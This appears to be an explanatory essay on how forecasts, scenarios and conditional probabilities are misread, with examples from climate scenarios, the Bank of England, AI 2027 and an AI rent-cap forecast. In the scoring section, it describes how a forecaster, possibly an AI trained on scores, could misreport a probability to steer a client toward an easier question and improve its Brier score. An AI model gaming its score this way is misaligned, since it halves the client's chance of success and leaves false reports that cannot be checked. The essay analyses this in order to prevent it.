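A scenario can be unlikely even if every step in it is likely. If a scenario has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all five happen is about 33%. If the steps tend to happen together, that chance can be higher, but it can't exceed the chance of any single step. This limit is called the conjunction rule, and it means that adding a detail to a scenario can lower its probability but never raise it.

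People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that Soviet-American relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, although relations could also be suspended without an invasion. They argue that people judge how likely a scenario is partly by how well it matches their idea of how things happen, and the invasion supplies a believable cause.

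Some of the difference may be reasonable. A forecaster who had not thought of an invasion learned of a possible cause by reading about one, so the mistake may have been the first group's low estimate. Either way, an outcome seemed more likely when it came with a story, and a language model can quickly write such a story for any outcome.

Readers can also make the reverse mistake, treating a scenario that didn't happen as a failed forecast. The five-step scenario has a 33% chance, but the chance that building falls under the cap is 55%, because it can fall for other reasons. If the large developer goes ahead with its project, a supporter of the cap may claim that the AI was wrong about building, even though this rules out only the five-step scenario.

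### Emission scenarios and "business as usual"

Climate scientists cannot say how much greenhouse gas people will emit by 2100, so they run their models on several emission scenarios. The IPCC published a set in 2000 without saying which were more likely. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in *Nature* the following year that policymakers needed probabilities and would invent their own if experts did not supply them. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, so nobody could estimate the scenarios' probabilities the way scientists do for natural events.

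Schneider's warning fits what happened to the next set of scenarios, published in 2011. The highest was RCP8.5. The 8.5 is extra heating in watts per square metre, though some people mistake it for degrees of warming. In RCP8.5, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. It was at roughly the 90th percentile of existing scenarios for a world without climate policy, so about 90% of them were lower. That did not give RCP8.5 a 10% chance, because the scenarios were not a random sample of possible futures.

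Many people nevertheless presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the likely result of doing nothing about climate change. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who develop scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. In 2017, two critics argued that there might not be enough recoverable coal for the scenario to happen. In 2020, Hausfather and Peters urged scientists to stop treating the worst case as the most likely one. One of their concerns, according to *Scientific American*, was that unreasonable scenarios could make the Paris Agreement's goals look harder to reach than they are.

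Defenders replied that RCP8.5 was still consistent with total carbon dioxide emissions so far, and that some dangers appear in models only at high warming. Warming could also release more greenhouse gas from natural sources than the scenario's developers had assumed, which would make lower human emissions more harmful. These are good reasons to study a high scenario, but they do not make it the most likely one. In *BAU wow wow*, Gavin Schmidt (2020) was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but did not think that doing so would change much of substance. The IPCC concluded in 2022, as quoted in Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*, that nobody should present high-end scenarios as business as usual.

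The label had spread by then, and it later helped people who wanted to dismiss climate science. In May 2026, after scientists had replaced the old scenarios, President Trump posted that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, point out that the IPCC neither produced RCP8.5 nor called it wrong, and that the scenario was not a prediction. But someone who had read for ten years that the world was heading for RCP8.5 could easily believe that a prediction had failed.

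People who want to praise climate policy can also misuse RCP8.5 to exaggerate progress, because expected warming by 2100 is now about 1.7°C lower than under that scenario. Hausfather and colleagues compare expected warming with the average of the older scenarios without climate policy, and estimate the improvement at about 0.7°C. Even this estimate is uncertain, because nobody knows what would have happened without the policies.

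### The newest climate scenarios

The new set has seven scenarios named for their emissions, such as High, Medium and Low. None assumes a world without climate policy. High assumes that governments roll back their current policies, and Medium assumes that they keep the policies they had in 2025. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that High is not "business as usual" and that Medium is not the "most likely" scenario.

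They still give no probabilities, because estimating them takes subjective judgments that researchers disagree on. They require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible. They expect people to consider the most extreme scenarios less likely than those in between, since they designed High to be "as high as plausible" and Very Low to be as low as plausible. This useful information is in the text of a long technical paper, while the scenarios' names will appear on every chart.

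The names seem to be an improvement. Pielke, a longstanding critic of RCP8.5, describes High as an exploratory scenario rather than a reference case, as its designers intended. Medium may be more easily misread, because its name suggests the middle and it continues current policies, which is what many people mean by "business as usual". It leads to about 2.9°C of warming by 2100 (Hausfather, 2026, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*), within the range of 2.5°C to 3°C that van Vuuren has separately said the world is on course for. A reader could understandably take Medium as the scientists' forecast, despite the explicit warning against this.

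The single temperature given for each scenario can also mislead. Hausfather's 90% range is 2.2°C to 3.9°C for Medium and 2.6°C to 4.4°C for High, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond. The world could therefore follow Medium and end up warmer than the central figure for High.

Climate scientists often call results based on scenarios projections instead of predictions. RealClimate (2026) explains that the results depend on human behaviour, which is hard to foresee. The distinction is sensible, but few people outside the field are likely to notice it in a headline.

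### The Bank of England's three scenarios

The Bank of England used to publish a central forecast for inflation with a fan chart around it. After it failed to foresee the surge in prices that followed the pandemic, it commissioned a review from Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. In 2024 he advised the Bank to drop its fan charts, give less prominence to the central forecast and use more scenarios to show the public the main risks and the reasons for its decisions (City AM, *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*). The Bank accepted all his recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke Backs BOE Scenarios, Axing Fan Charts*.

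The Bank of England went furthest in April 2026, when war with Iran had made energy prices hard to predict. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gave three scenarios and no central forecast.

| Scenario | Energy prices | Further rises in wages and prices | Peak inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follow the path implied by futures markets | None | 3.6% |
| B | Similar peak, slower fall | Modest | 3.7% |
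| C | Rise sharply and stay high for a long time | Much stronger | 6.2% |

The letters are neutral, but other people soon added labels. Reuters (2026) headed its summary of A "least inflationary", and investingLive (2026) called the three mild, moderate and severe. These labels are fair. A bigger problem was that much of the coverage led with C, the severe scenario. *Bank of England sounds warning of interest rate hikes ahead* (Kelso, 2026) opened with inflation of 6.2% and interest rates of 5.25%, attributed them to a worst-case scenario, and explained in the next paragraph that they were not a forecast. The wealth manager Rathbones left the scenario out of its headline, *Inflation could rise to 6.2%, forcing six base rate hikes* (2026), and its summary described the 5.25% as "within forecasts". A news story that Metals Mine reproduced mentioned the scenario, but then reported that the Bank's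 "updated forecasts" suggested inflation above 6%.

In *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), who sits on the committee that sets interest rates, told an audience in June that Bank staff had set energy prices in scenario C at about the 95th percentile of what options prices implied. The markets therefore implied a roughly 5% chance that energy prices would be at least that high. By the conjunction rule, the chance of this happening together with strong rises in wages and other prices was no greater. A reader told only that "inflation could rise to 6.2%" would not know this.

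Because the Bank gave no probabilities for its scenarios, readers who wanted to know what it expected had to rely on individual officials' words about likelihood. The governor, Andrew Bailey, put most weight on B and "some weight" on C, while his deputy Sarah Breeden also favoured B and did not see C as "likely", according to Morningstar's *Outlook for BoE rates uncertain after "active" hold*.

The choice of scenarios also left out some possibilities. The Bank considered nine combinations of three paths for energy prices and three strengths of further rises in wages and prices. It published only the three in which both became worse together, so someone who expected expensive energy but little pressure on wages could not find that combination. Taylor later showed all nine on one chart, which made the presentation less simple.

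Opinions of the new approach differ. Brown (2026) complained in a broker's commentary, *April 2026 BoE Review*, that the scenarios were too far apart to give any signal. Former members of the rate-setting committee told Central Banking that scenarios were still the best approach in such uncertain times. Taylor thinks the Bank needs both scenarios and a central forecast, partly because other people will fill the gap if the Bank does not say what it expects. Other central banks are also using scenarios more, but in addition to fan charts, according to the BIS's *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty*.

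These reactions show how journalists and investors used the scenarios, but not what the public understood. *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026), an experiment the Bank has since published, found that the fan charts Bernanke had wanted to eliminate were the best of six formats at showing both the expected path and the uncertainty. It did not test scenarios, so it cannot show whether the Bank's replacement for fan charts is better or worse.

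### A year in a title

*AI 2027* is a scenario, but the year in its title looks like a prediction. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. It describes in detail how AI systems might take over AI research in 2027 and soon become far more capable than people.

AI 2027's authors never claimed to be confident about the year. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that when the scenario was published, Kokotajlo thought there was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all intellectual work) by 2028. For Eli Lifland, another author, the equivalent date was 2031. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the team began writing, and Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that nearly all the authors still saw it as one of the most likely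 years.

The most likely year for an event can still be an unlikely one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance that an event happens in 2026, 20% for 2027, 17% for 2028 and 48% for all later years combined, with no later year above 10%. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that the event does not happen then. The median is in 2028, because the total passes 50% during that year. People can therefore quote 2027 to make the forecast sound urgent or 2028 to make it sound cautious.

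Several news organisations reported the authors' new forecasts as a postponed prediction. A headline in *Inc* claimed that an expert had "predicted AI would end humanity in 2027" and was now changing his timeline. The AI Futures Project objected that such articles implied a confidence its authors had never had. Some articles also compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of a new one, or attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast based on Lifland's assumptions.

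The size of the delay depends on the date it is measured from. Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 was December 2030, which is about three and a half years after the middle of 2027 but about two and a half years after his own earlier median.

The authors accept part of the blame because they had not shown their old medians or their new most likely years very prominently. They have added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword, and their website now shows Kokotajlo's forecast by default. Those changes will help people who visit the website, but the title still includes the year, and far more people will see it than the foreword. The title's defenders are probably right that a vaguer one would have attracted less attention, but most of the attention went to the year.

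### Designing a set of scenarios

An AI system could write four scenarios for the rent-cap forecast and give each a probability. The first row below is the five-step scenario, which has a 33% chance of happening if the council adopts the cap. The chance of adoption is 40%, so the scenario's overall chance is 13%.

| Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| The council adopts the cap, developers and workers leave, and building falls | 13% |
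| The council adopts the cap, the city speeds up permits, and building holds up | 12% |
| The council rejects the cap, high interest rates deter builders, and building falls | 17% |
| The council rejects the cap, demand stays strong, and building holds up | 28% |
| Anything else | 30% |

The last row, "anything else", covers every outcome outside the four stories. Without it, readers may assume that one of the stories must come true, and the system would have to inflate their probabilities to make them add up to 100%. But a reader who adds the probabilities of the two stories in which building falls gets 30%, well below the forecast of 46%, because building also falls in more than half of the "anything else" cases. The overall 46% should therefore appear beside the scenarios.

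The landlords' association could still quote only the first row, but it would have to delete the 13% to make the story sound like the AI's prediction, and anyone who checked the original would notice the deletion. Probabilities may also help honest readers, since people in the experiments on ambiguous ranges disagreed less when researchers made clear which values were likely. But those experiments did not use stories, and a vivid story may sway people even with a small number beside it.

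*Making scenarios add up* (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026), by Bank of England staff, describes statistical tools for checking whether a set of scenarios captures the main risks to the economy. An AI developer could use a similar check to find important possibilities missing from its scenarios, but readers would still need to see how much probability the scenarios leave out.

Giving the scenarios equal length and detail is also sensible. Tversky and Kahneman's result suggests that readers would think developers leaving was more likely than strong demand if the first got a page and the second got one line. But each of their forecasters judged only one description, and people who can compare four scenarios side by side may be harder to sway.

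The arguments about what to call scenarios and how many to present rest more on experience than on experiments. Journalists replaced the Bank's neutral letters in less than a day, so a short factual name such as "cap adopted, building falls" may work better, because they have less reason to replace it. Taylor recalled in his speech that Charles Goodhart, a former member of the Bank's committee, has warned that people who see an odd number of scenarios tend to assume the middle one is central. That assumption was not far wrong in April, because Bailey favoured scenario B, but it might be badly wrong next time. With four scenarios there is no middle one, although readers could still average the middle two.

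### The planners' reply

Many scenario planners would object to the probabilities. They write scenarios to help people prepare, and a scenario can do that even if it never happens. The High climate scenario helps engineers test whether sea defences would cope if climate policy failed. Lifland makes a similar case for *AI 2027*. He accepts that vague statements are more likely to be true, but thinks it is worth working through a specific course of events in detail even if it is unlikely. Officials who see "5%" might stop reading, and then the scenario would not help them prepare.

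This is a good reply when the question is whether a plan would survive. A city treasurer can check whether the budget could withstand a collapse in permit fees without knowing how likely a collapse is. The reply is weaker when preparation costs money. Suppose a $1 million programme would save the city $5 million if construction collapsed and would otherwise be wasted. On average, the programme pays for itself only if the chance of a collapse is above 20%. A treasurer who has a scenario but no probability must guess whether the chance is that high, and one who already likes the programme will probably guess that it is.

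Van Vuuren and colleagues can at least argue that researchers disagree on how to estimate the probability of an emission path to 2100, but an AI system cannot say the same of an event it has already given a probability, such as a 55% chance that construction will decline with the cap in place. If it adds a story about developers leaving, the story's first sentence can give both that 55% and the 33% chance that events will follow the story.

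## Conditional forecasts and the choice of which condition to quote

A council member deciding how to vote on the rent cap mainly needs two probabilities: the chance that home building falls if the council adopts the cap, and the chance that it falls if the council does not. These are conditional forecasts, and several AI companies now offer them. They are useful because they let people compare the choices they actually have. But one forecast contains several conditional probabilities, and people on each side can quote the one they like.

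### Conditional probabilities and their reverses

The conditional probability P(Y | A), read as "the probability of Y given A", is the chance of Y counting only the cases in which A happens:

P(Y | A) = P(A and Y) / P(A)

In the rent-cap forecast, A is the council adopting the cap and Y is a fall in home building. The system gives P(A) = 40%, P(Y | A) = 55% and P(Y | not A) = 40%. Multiplying these gives the chance of each combination.

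| | Building falls | Building does not fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council adopts the cap | 0.4 × 0.55 = 22% | 0.4 × 0.45 = 18% | 40% |
| Council does not adopt it | 0.6 × 0.40 = 24% | 0.6 × 0.60 = 36% | 60% |
| Total | 46% | 54% | 100% |

The first column adds up to the overall 46%.

Anyone can also reverse the condition. If building falls, the chance that the council adopted the cap is 0.22 / 0.46, or about 48%. This reverse conditional gives both sides another figure to quote.

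| True statement | Figure | Who might quote it |
|---|---|---|
| "If building holds up, the council probably rejected the cap" | 0.36 / 0.54 = 67% | Landlords |
| "If building falls, the council probably rejected the cap" | 0.24 / 0.46 = 52% | Tenants |
| "There is only a 22% chance of a cap followed by a fall" | 22% | Tenants |

The tenants' figures depend heavily on the council being likely to reject the cap, which is no evidence about what a cap would do. If the chance of adoption were 80% instead of 40%, and the chances of a fall in building stayed at 55% with a cap and 40% without one, the chance of a cap followed by a fall would double to 44%. The chance that a city where building fell had a cap would rise from 48% to 85%. But the difference that matters to a voter, how much a cap raises the chance of a fall, would still be 15 points. Hardly anyone needs to know how likely a cap is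 given a fall, because by the time people know whether building fell, they will also know how the council voted.

### Each side picks its own probability

People often confuse a conditional probability with its reverse, although the two can differ greatly. About three quarters of NBA players are Black, but only about one Black American man in 43,000 plays in the NBA. The example comes from *It depends* (Van Boven, Ramos and colleagues, 2019), which tested whether people's politics affect which of the two probabilities they consider important.

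Their studies concerned policies that restrict a large group to prevent something rare. In Israel, 307 students considered a plan to expel Eritrean and Sudanese asylum seekers from south Tel Aviv to reduce crime. In the United States, 576 adults considered two policies, a travel ban on several mostly Muslim countries and a ban on assault weapons. For each policy, people saw four statistics and chose the most important one for deciding whether to support it. These were the statistics for the travel ban:

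- 17% of immigrants came from Muslim countries;
- 0.00001% of immigrants were terrorists;
- 72% of terrorist immigrants came from Muslim countries;
- 0.00004% of immigrants from Muslim countries were terrorists.

The 72% is the hit rate, the share of terrorists who belong to the restricted group, while the 0.00004% is the risk within the group, the share of its members who are terrorists.

| Policy | Supporters choosing the hit rate | Opponents choosing the hit rate | Supporters choosing the group risk | Opponents choosing the group risk |
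|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expelling asylum seekers | 56% | 19% | 10% | 49% |
| Travel ban | 62% | 8% | 6% | 56% |
| Assault weapons ban | 56% | 14% | 9% | 53% |

The pattern was the same for policies popular with the right and with the left. Both American camps considered the statistics about equally accurate, so they were not disagreeing about the facts. Of the 359 Americans who supported one ban and opposed the other, 62% chose the hit rate for one policy and either the group risk or the overall rate of the rare event for the other, which a general preference for hit rates can't easily explain.

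Van Boven and colleagues argue that the group risk is the more relevant figure and that people who merely had different values would agree, but this is debatable. Four of the six mass shooters in their statistics owned an assault weapon, which suggests an upper limit on how many shootings a ban could prevent. Only 4 of 12 million owners had committed a mass shooting, which suggests how many harmless people a ban would affect. Someone who cares most about safety could reasonably focus on the first figure, and someone who cares most about gun owners' rights on the second, so some of the disagreement may reflect values and not motivated reading.

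Neither figure compares the group with everyone else. In the Israeli statistics, asylum seekers made up 54% of offenders but also 52% of residents. About 1% of them had committed a crime, and so had about 1% of the other residents. Participants could have worked this out from the numbers they saw, but nobody showed them the comparison.

In four further studies, people chose a statistic to put in a persuasive letter to a politician. They chose nearly the same statistics as people who were choosing what mattered to them personally, and the partisan differences were only slightly larger.

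Americans who were good with numbers disagreed more along political lines than those who were not. The Israeli study found no such effect, perhaps because nearly all the students were good with numbers. The American result supports the theory of motivated numeracy, which other researchers have mostly failed to confirm. Another possible explanation is that some online participants who did badly on the number test answered carelessly, and careless answers make any difference between groups look smaller.

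To test a remedy, the researchers also asked people which statistic an unbiased expert would consider most important. The table shows the percentage-point difference between supporters and opponents.

| Policy | Hit rate, own view | Hit rate, expert's view | Group risk, own view | Group risk, expert's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expelling asylum seekers | 37 | 14 | 39 | 16 |
| Travel ban | 54 | 24 | 50 | 38 |
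| Assault weapons ban | 42 | 17 | 44 | 21 |

Thinking about an expert more than halved most of the differences. In Israel, where only about 100 students answered each version of the question, the reduction was not quite statistically significant. People may have guessed what an expert would say without changing their own minds. Still, this is one of the few remedies for selective reading that have worked on issues as divisive as guns and immigration.

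### Why "if" does not mean "because"

A forecast that building has a 55% chance of falling if the council adopts the cap, and a 40% chance otherwise, does not imply that the cap is bad for building, though someone who hears it will probably conclude that it is. Suppose the cap has no effect on building. A local slump could still produce these numbers, because in a slump more tenants struggle with the rent, which makes councils more likely to cap it, and developers build less whether or not there is a cap. The table shows how often building would fall in 1,000 such cities.

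| | With a cap | Without a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Cities in a slump | 196 of 280 (70%) | 168 of 240 (70%) |
| Other cities | 24 of 120 (20%) | 72 of 360 (20%) |
| All cities | 220 of 400 (55%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |

The cap has no effect on building, whether or not a city is in a slump. Building falls more often in cities with a cap only because 70% of them are in a slump, compared with 40% of cities without a cap. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, but a council would not protect construction by rejecting the cap.

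*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses a standard notation for this distinction. P(Y | X) is the chance of Y in cases where X happens, and P(Y | do(X)) is the chance of Y if someone makes X happen. In the example, P(fall | cap) is 55%. But 52% of all the cities are in a slump, so if every city had to adopt a cap, building would fall in 0.52 × 70% + 0.48 × 20% = 46% of them. The share would also be 46% if no city could adopt one.

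The two conditional forecasts can also be the same when the condition does affect the outcome. If councils mostly cap rents in booming cities, for example, a cap could do real damage without the forecasts differing. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide for the company's customers, advises that if the two forecasts are nearly identical, the condition does not bear on the outcome. Such a condition doesn't help predict the outcome, but it could still affect it. The company has a separate tool that treats choices the customer controls as causal questions.

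In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) points out that a bad economy might help the Democrats win an election and then continue, so that their victory would predict a bad economy without causing it. Experts told him that an AI system could get closer to the causal answer by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for a machine. At least one company tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works.

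In the rent-cap example, separating the cities in a slump from the rest is enough to show that the cap does nothing. A real forecaster would first have to think of the slump, and would also have to avoid separating cities by anything the cap itself changes. If caps drive developers away, comparing only cities that kept their developers would hide the damage.

### When a forecast changes the vote

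Council members may read the forecast before they vote. Suppose it turns some of them against the cap, and the chance of adoption drops from 40% to 20%. The overall chance of a fall in building is then 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 43%, so publishing the 46% forecast has made it wrong. The conditional forecasts, 55% with the cap and 40% without it, may still be right.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, study forecasts that influence what they predict. In one of their examples, officials order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many COVID-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always keeps cases low. A forecast of 80% then leads to distancing and few cases, while a forecast of 20% leads to no action and many cases, so no single probability can be right. A forecaster can instead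 give two conditional forecasts, many cases without distancing and few with it, and these remain correct after officials read them.

This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition, and if nothing else influences both the condition and the outcome. With the rent cap, either assumption could be false. Developers might read the 55% forecast and cancel projects before the council votes. Or, if slumps matter as in the example above, a council that has read the forecast might cap rents only in a slump. The chance of a fall with the cap would then be 70%, so the published 55% would be wrong too.

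Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because only one of the two conditions ever occurs. Boeken and colleagues show how a forecaster could exploit this. Suppose a client will take whichever of two options has the higher forecast chance of success, and the true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the client picks the better option and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives the better option 20%, the client picks the other one, and the expected score improves to about 0.19 because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. The client's chance of success has halved, and nobody can check the false 20% because nobody tried that option.

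Forecasters have little to gain from influencing the condition when the outcome is about equally hard to predict either way. For the rent cap, an honest forecaster can expect a Brier score of 0.2475 if the council adopts the cap and 0.24 if it does not. But Boeken and colleagues prove that, in general, no ordinary scoring rule can guarantee honest conditional forecasts when the forecasts may affect the condition. They propose two ways around this problem.

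One approach is to reward the forecaster for how well the decision turns out for the decision-maker, with a small bonus for accuracy. This requires a clear goal, which a council divided between landlords and tenants does not have. It also gives the forecaster no reason to be exact about the rejected option, as long as the right option still looks better, so a voter could not be sure how large the difference between the options is.

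The other is to remove the effect of difficulty from the score. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected Brier score is

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part is the forecaster's error, and the second is uncertainty that no forecaster could avoid. Subtracting an estimate of the second part removes the reward for steering people towards easy questions. The estimate needs at least two outcomes under each condition, so it could work for a system that advises hundreds of cities but not for a single vote.

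Training could favour the same distortions even in an AI system that was not deliberately deceptive, if its developer rewarded good scores on questions that the system's own forecasts had influenced. Past events are safer for training because new forecasts cannot affect them.

### How well AI systems answer conditional questions

The best AI systems are roughly as accurate as skilled humans on ordinary questions, but their conditional forecasts seem to be worse. Alexander, writing in November 2026, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and would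 not guess whether the systems were better or worse than an average smart person.

The institute's researchers have since used simulated worlds, because they can replay a simulation and see what happens under each condition. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a longer follow-up to the paper that set out the notation, tested 24 language models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities and fight wars. The researchers let the computer play eight games to turn 60, then replayed the rest of each game 1,000 times. The true probability of an event was the share of replays in which it happened.

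Each model read a report on a game and forecast an event. It then learned one fact about the next 30 turns, for example that two civilisations had gone to war, and forecast the event again. The researchers worked out the right answer using only the replays in which that fact was true. The table shows the models' typical errors, converted from their scores on 400 such questions.

| Forecast | Typical error (root mean square) |
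|---|---|
| Average model, after learning the fact | 34 points |
| Best model, after learning the fact | 30 points |
| How often similar events happened in other games, ignoring the fact | 25 points |
| The event's true probability before the fact, ignoring the fact | 12 points |

When a fact changed the true probability by more than 5 points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, and on average their new forecasts were no better than their old ones. They did worst when the fact and the question were about the same quantity, for example when they were told that a civilisation had lost three cities and had to forecast how many it would have later. In such cases, the changes made forecasts worse on average for 23 of the 24 models.

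The bottom row of the table suggests that the models' main difficulty was judging how likely the events were in the first place, rather than how the condition changed those probabilities. A forecaster who knew each event's original probability and ignored the condition would have easily beaten every model.

The models did better in a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people. Lee and colleagues told the models that 25%, 50% or 90% of the population would get a vaccine on day 21, and asked how many people would catch the disease by day 40 or day 60. This is a causal question, since the researchers imposed the vaccination. All 23 models that answered every question beat a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine, and 22 also beat their own forecasts for the same epidemic without it. However, the models had information about how infectious the disease was and how well the vaccine worked, and epidemics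 of this kind follow textbook equations, which don't exist for rent caps.

These tests probably understate what AI systems can do. The researchers used the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could, and the models saw only a partial report of each game. The panel was made up of general-purpose models rather than the specialised systems that lead the forecasting rankings. For now, it seems reasonable to trust an AI system more on the direction of a difference, such as whether building is likelier to fall with the cap, than on its size, such as whether it is 5 points or 15.

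### What to publish together

A conditional forecast needs the probability under each condition, the probability of the condition itself, the overall probability and a statement about cause. For the rent cap, it could read:

> Home building has a 55% chance of falling if the council adopts the rent cap and a 40% chance if it does not. The council has a 40% chance of adopting the cap, so the overall chance of a fall is 46%. A weak local economy could lead to both a cap and less building, so the 15-point difference is not an estimate of the cap's effect.

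Putting the 55% and the 40% in one sentence gives voters the comparison that landlords and tenants would each leave out. Stating the probability of the condition matters most when that probability is low. "A 90% chance of a slump if the bank fails" is much less frightening to a reader who knows that the bank has a 1% chance of failing. Lenders and others who must plan before the vote can use the overall figure. Readers can also check the arithmetic, since any three of the four numbers determine the fourth as long as the two conditional probabilities differ.

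FutureSearch already does part of this. Its system forecasts both possibilities together and shows them side by side with one shared explanation, which helps keep them consistent. But its standard output for a conditional forecast omits the probability of the condition and the overall figure. The company argues that an overall figure is less informative to customers than the conditional ones. That is true for someone who can influence the condition or expects to learn soon whether it holds, but not for the lender.

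The statement about cause should be as specific as the system can make it. If the system has separately estimated the causal effect, it should give that number. Otherwise, naming a plausible common cause is probably better than a general warning that correlation is not causation, which many readers have learned to skip.

The support for this format comes more from arithmetic than from experiments. Van Boven and colleagues' participants saw all four statistics together and still chose the ones that suited their side, so showing the numbers together will not stop everyone from cherry-picking. But those participants had to pick a single statistic, and none of the four compared the restricted group with other people. The rent-cap sentence gives readers that kind of comparison. Adding that a neutral adviser would compare the 55% with the 40% might also help, since thinking about an unbiased expert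 reduced disagreement in both studies.

Nobody appears to have tested the full format on readers who want opposite answers. The statement about cause is the part least certain to work. In Flugstad and Windschitl's experiments, the doctor's reasons affected patients' optimism even when the doctor had said that the number already took those reasons into account. A landlord could similarly accept that the 15 points are not the cap's effect and still feel that the forecast has proved the cap harmful.

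## What is lost when a forecast is quoted, retold or summarised

Most people who hear about the rent-cap forecast will never read the AI system's answer. They will see a summary or a headline, or hear a remark from someone who has read it. Each version is shorter than the one before and leaves something out, even if nobody means to mislead.

| Version | Wording | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "An AI system gives a 55% chance that home building falls if the council adopts the rent cap." | The 40% chance without the cap, the overall 46%, the dates and the warning about cause |
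| Headline | "Rent cap likely to hit home building, AI predicts" | The number, and the difference between "if" and "because" |
| Remark | "Apparently nobody's going to build here any more." | The condition, the forecaster and any sign of doubt |

*The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) cites the example of a 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. The executive summary left out several qualifications that were in the full estimate, and the conclusions became more definite as the draft moved up the chain of command.

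### Retelling from person to person

Psychologists study retelling with chains in which each person passes a message to the next. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) reports an experiment with 15 chains of about ten people each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about the benefits and dangers of triclosan, an antibacterial chemical. The first person then discussed triclosan with the second, the second with the third, and so on.

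The researchers tracked 61 pieces of information. In one typical chain, the first conversation covered 30 of them, but only 3 reached the end, all distorted. Messages from different chains also differed more as they were passed on. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's message was missing from another's at the start, and 87% was missing by the tenth position.

As people retold the information, the facts dropped out sooner than the alarm. Statements that triclosan was safe disappeared faster than statements that it was dangerous. People who thought it risky tended to pass on a more worrying account, though the correlation was weak. Listeners' own views moved towards the slant of what they had heard. In computer simulations based on these results, a balanced message passed through a group of like-minded people ended up matching what the group already believed. If landlords pass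 the rent-cap forecast to one another, they may therefore still be passing on the gloom long after they have stopped mentioning the 55%.

In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) had people pass written messages along 14 chains, each starting from balanced articles. Messages about nuclear energy became more negative along the chain, but messages about food additives, which worried people less, did not change significantly. A forecast about a city's building permits may also cause less worry than nuclear energy, and so may not become more negative when retold.

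Graeber and colleagues' experiments are more relevant because they used forecasts. People listened to a one-minute forecast about the economy and recorded a voice message passing it on. They earned more if their message affected listeners' beliefs in the same way as the original. The researchers varied whether the forecast was for a rise or a fall and how reliable it sounded. Other people then heard either the original or a retold version.

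Retelling reduced the effect of a forecast's direction on listeners' beliefs about what it predicted by 34%, and the effect of its reliability on their beliefs about how reliable it was by 91%. Only about a third of the retold messages mentioned reliability. In a newer version of the paper, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2026) describe the loss for reliability as more than twice the loss for direction, instead of about three times.

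For a yes-or-no event, the probability shows how sure the forecaster is, and so how far to rely on the claim. When people retell a forecast that there is a 55% chance "building will fall", the 55% is probably the part they are most likely to drop. After retelling, listeners reacted about equally to reliable and unreliable forecasts, so a 55% chance may sound much like a 95% chance to someone who hears it second-hand.

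When asked afterwards, the speakers could still say how reliable the forecast was, and they thought this was as important as the prediction itself. It just didn't come to mind while they were talking. The gap disappeared when the recording screen reminded them to mention both. People rarely get such a reminder in ordinary conversation. In a large collection of British conversations, people asking for information almost never asked how reliable it was. A website could show a reminder when someone presses its share button, but not when they tell a friend about the forecast aloud.

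### Hedges in the news

News stories can change how certain a claim sounds, even though journalists usually have the text in front of them. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that about 30% of scientific findings become exaggerated in media coverage. The paper also compared scientific findings with the matching sentences in news stories and found that the degree of certainty differed in about 24% of cases, including some where the news sentence was less certain. That figure depends on an AI judge, although the judge agreed with the average human opinion better than a typical individual did.

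Most of these news sentences therefore kept roughly the right degree of certainty. Headlines have much less room for qualifications. Some hedges may also disappear before a journalist sees the research. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" have become 23% rarer in machine-learning abstracts since language models came into use, though other changes in the field could have contributed.

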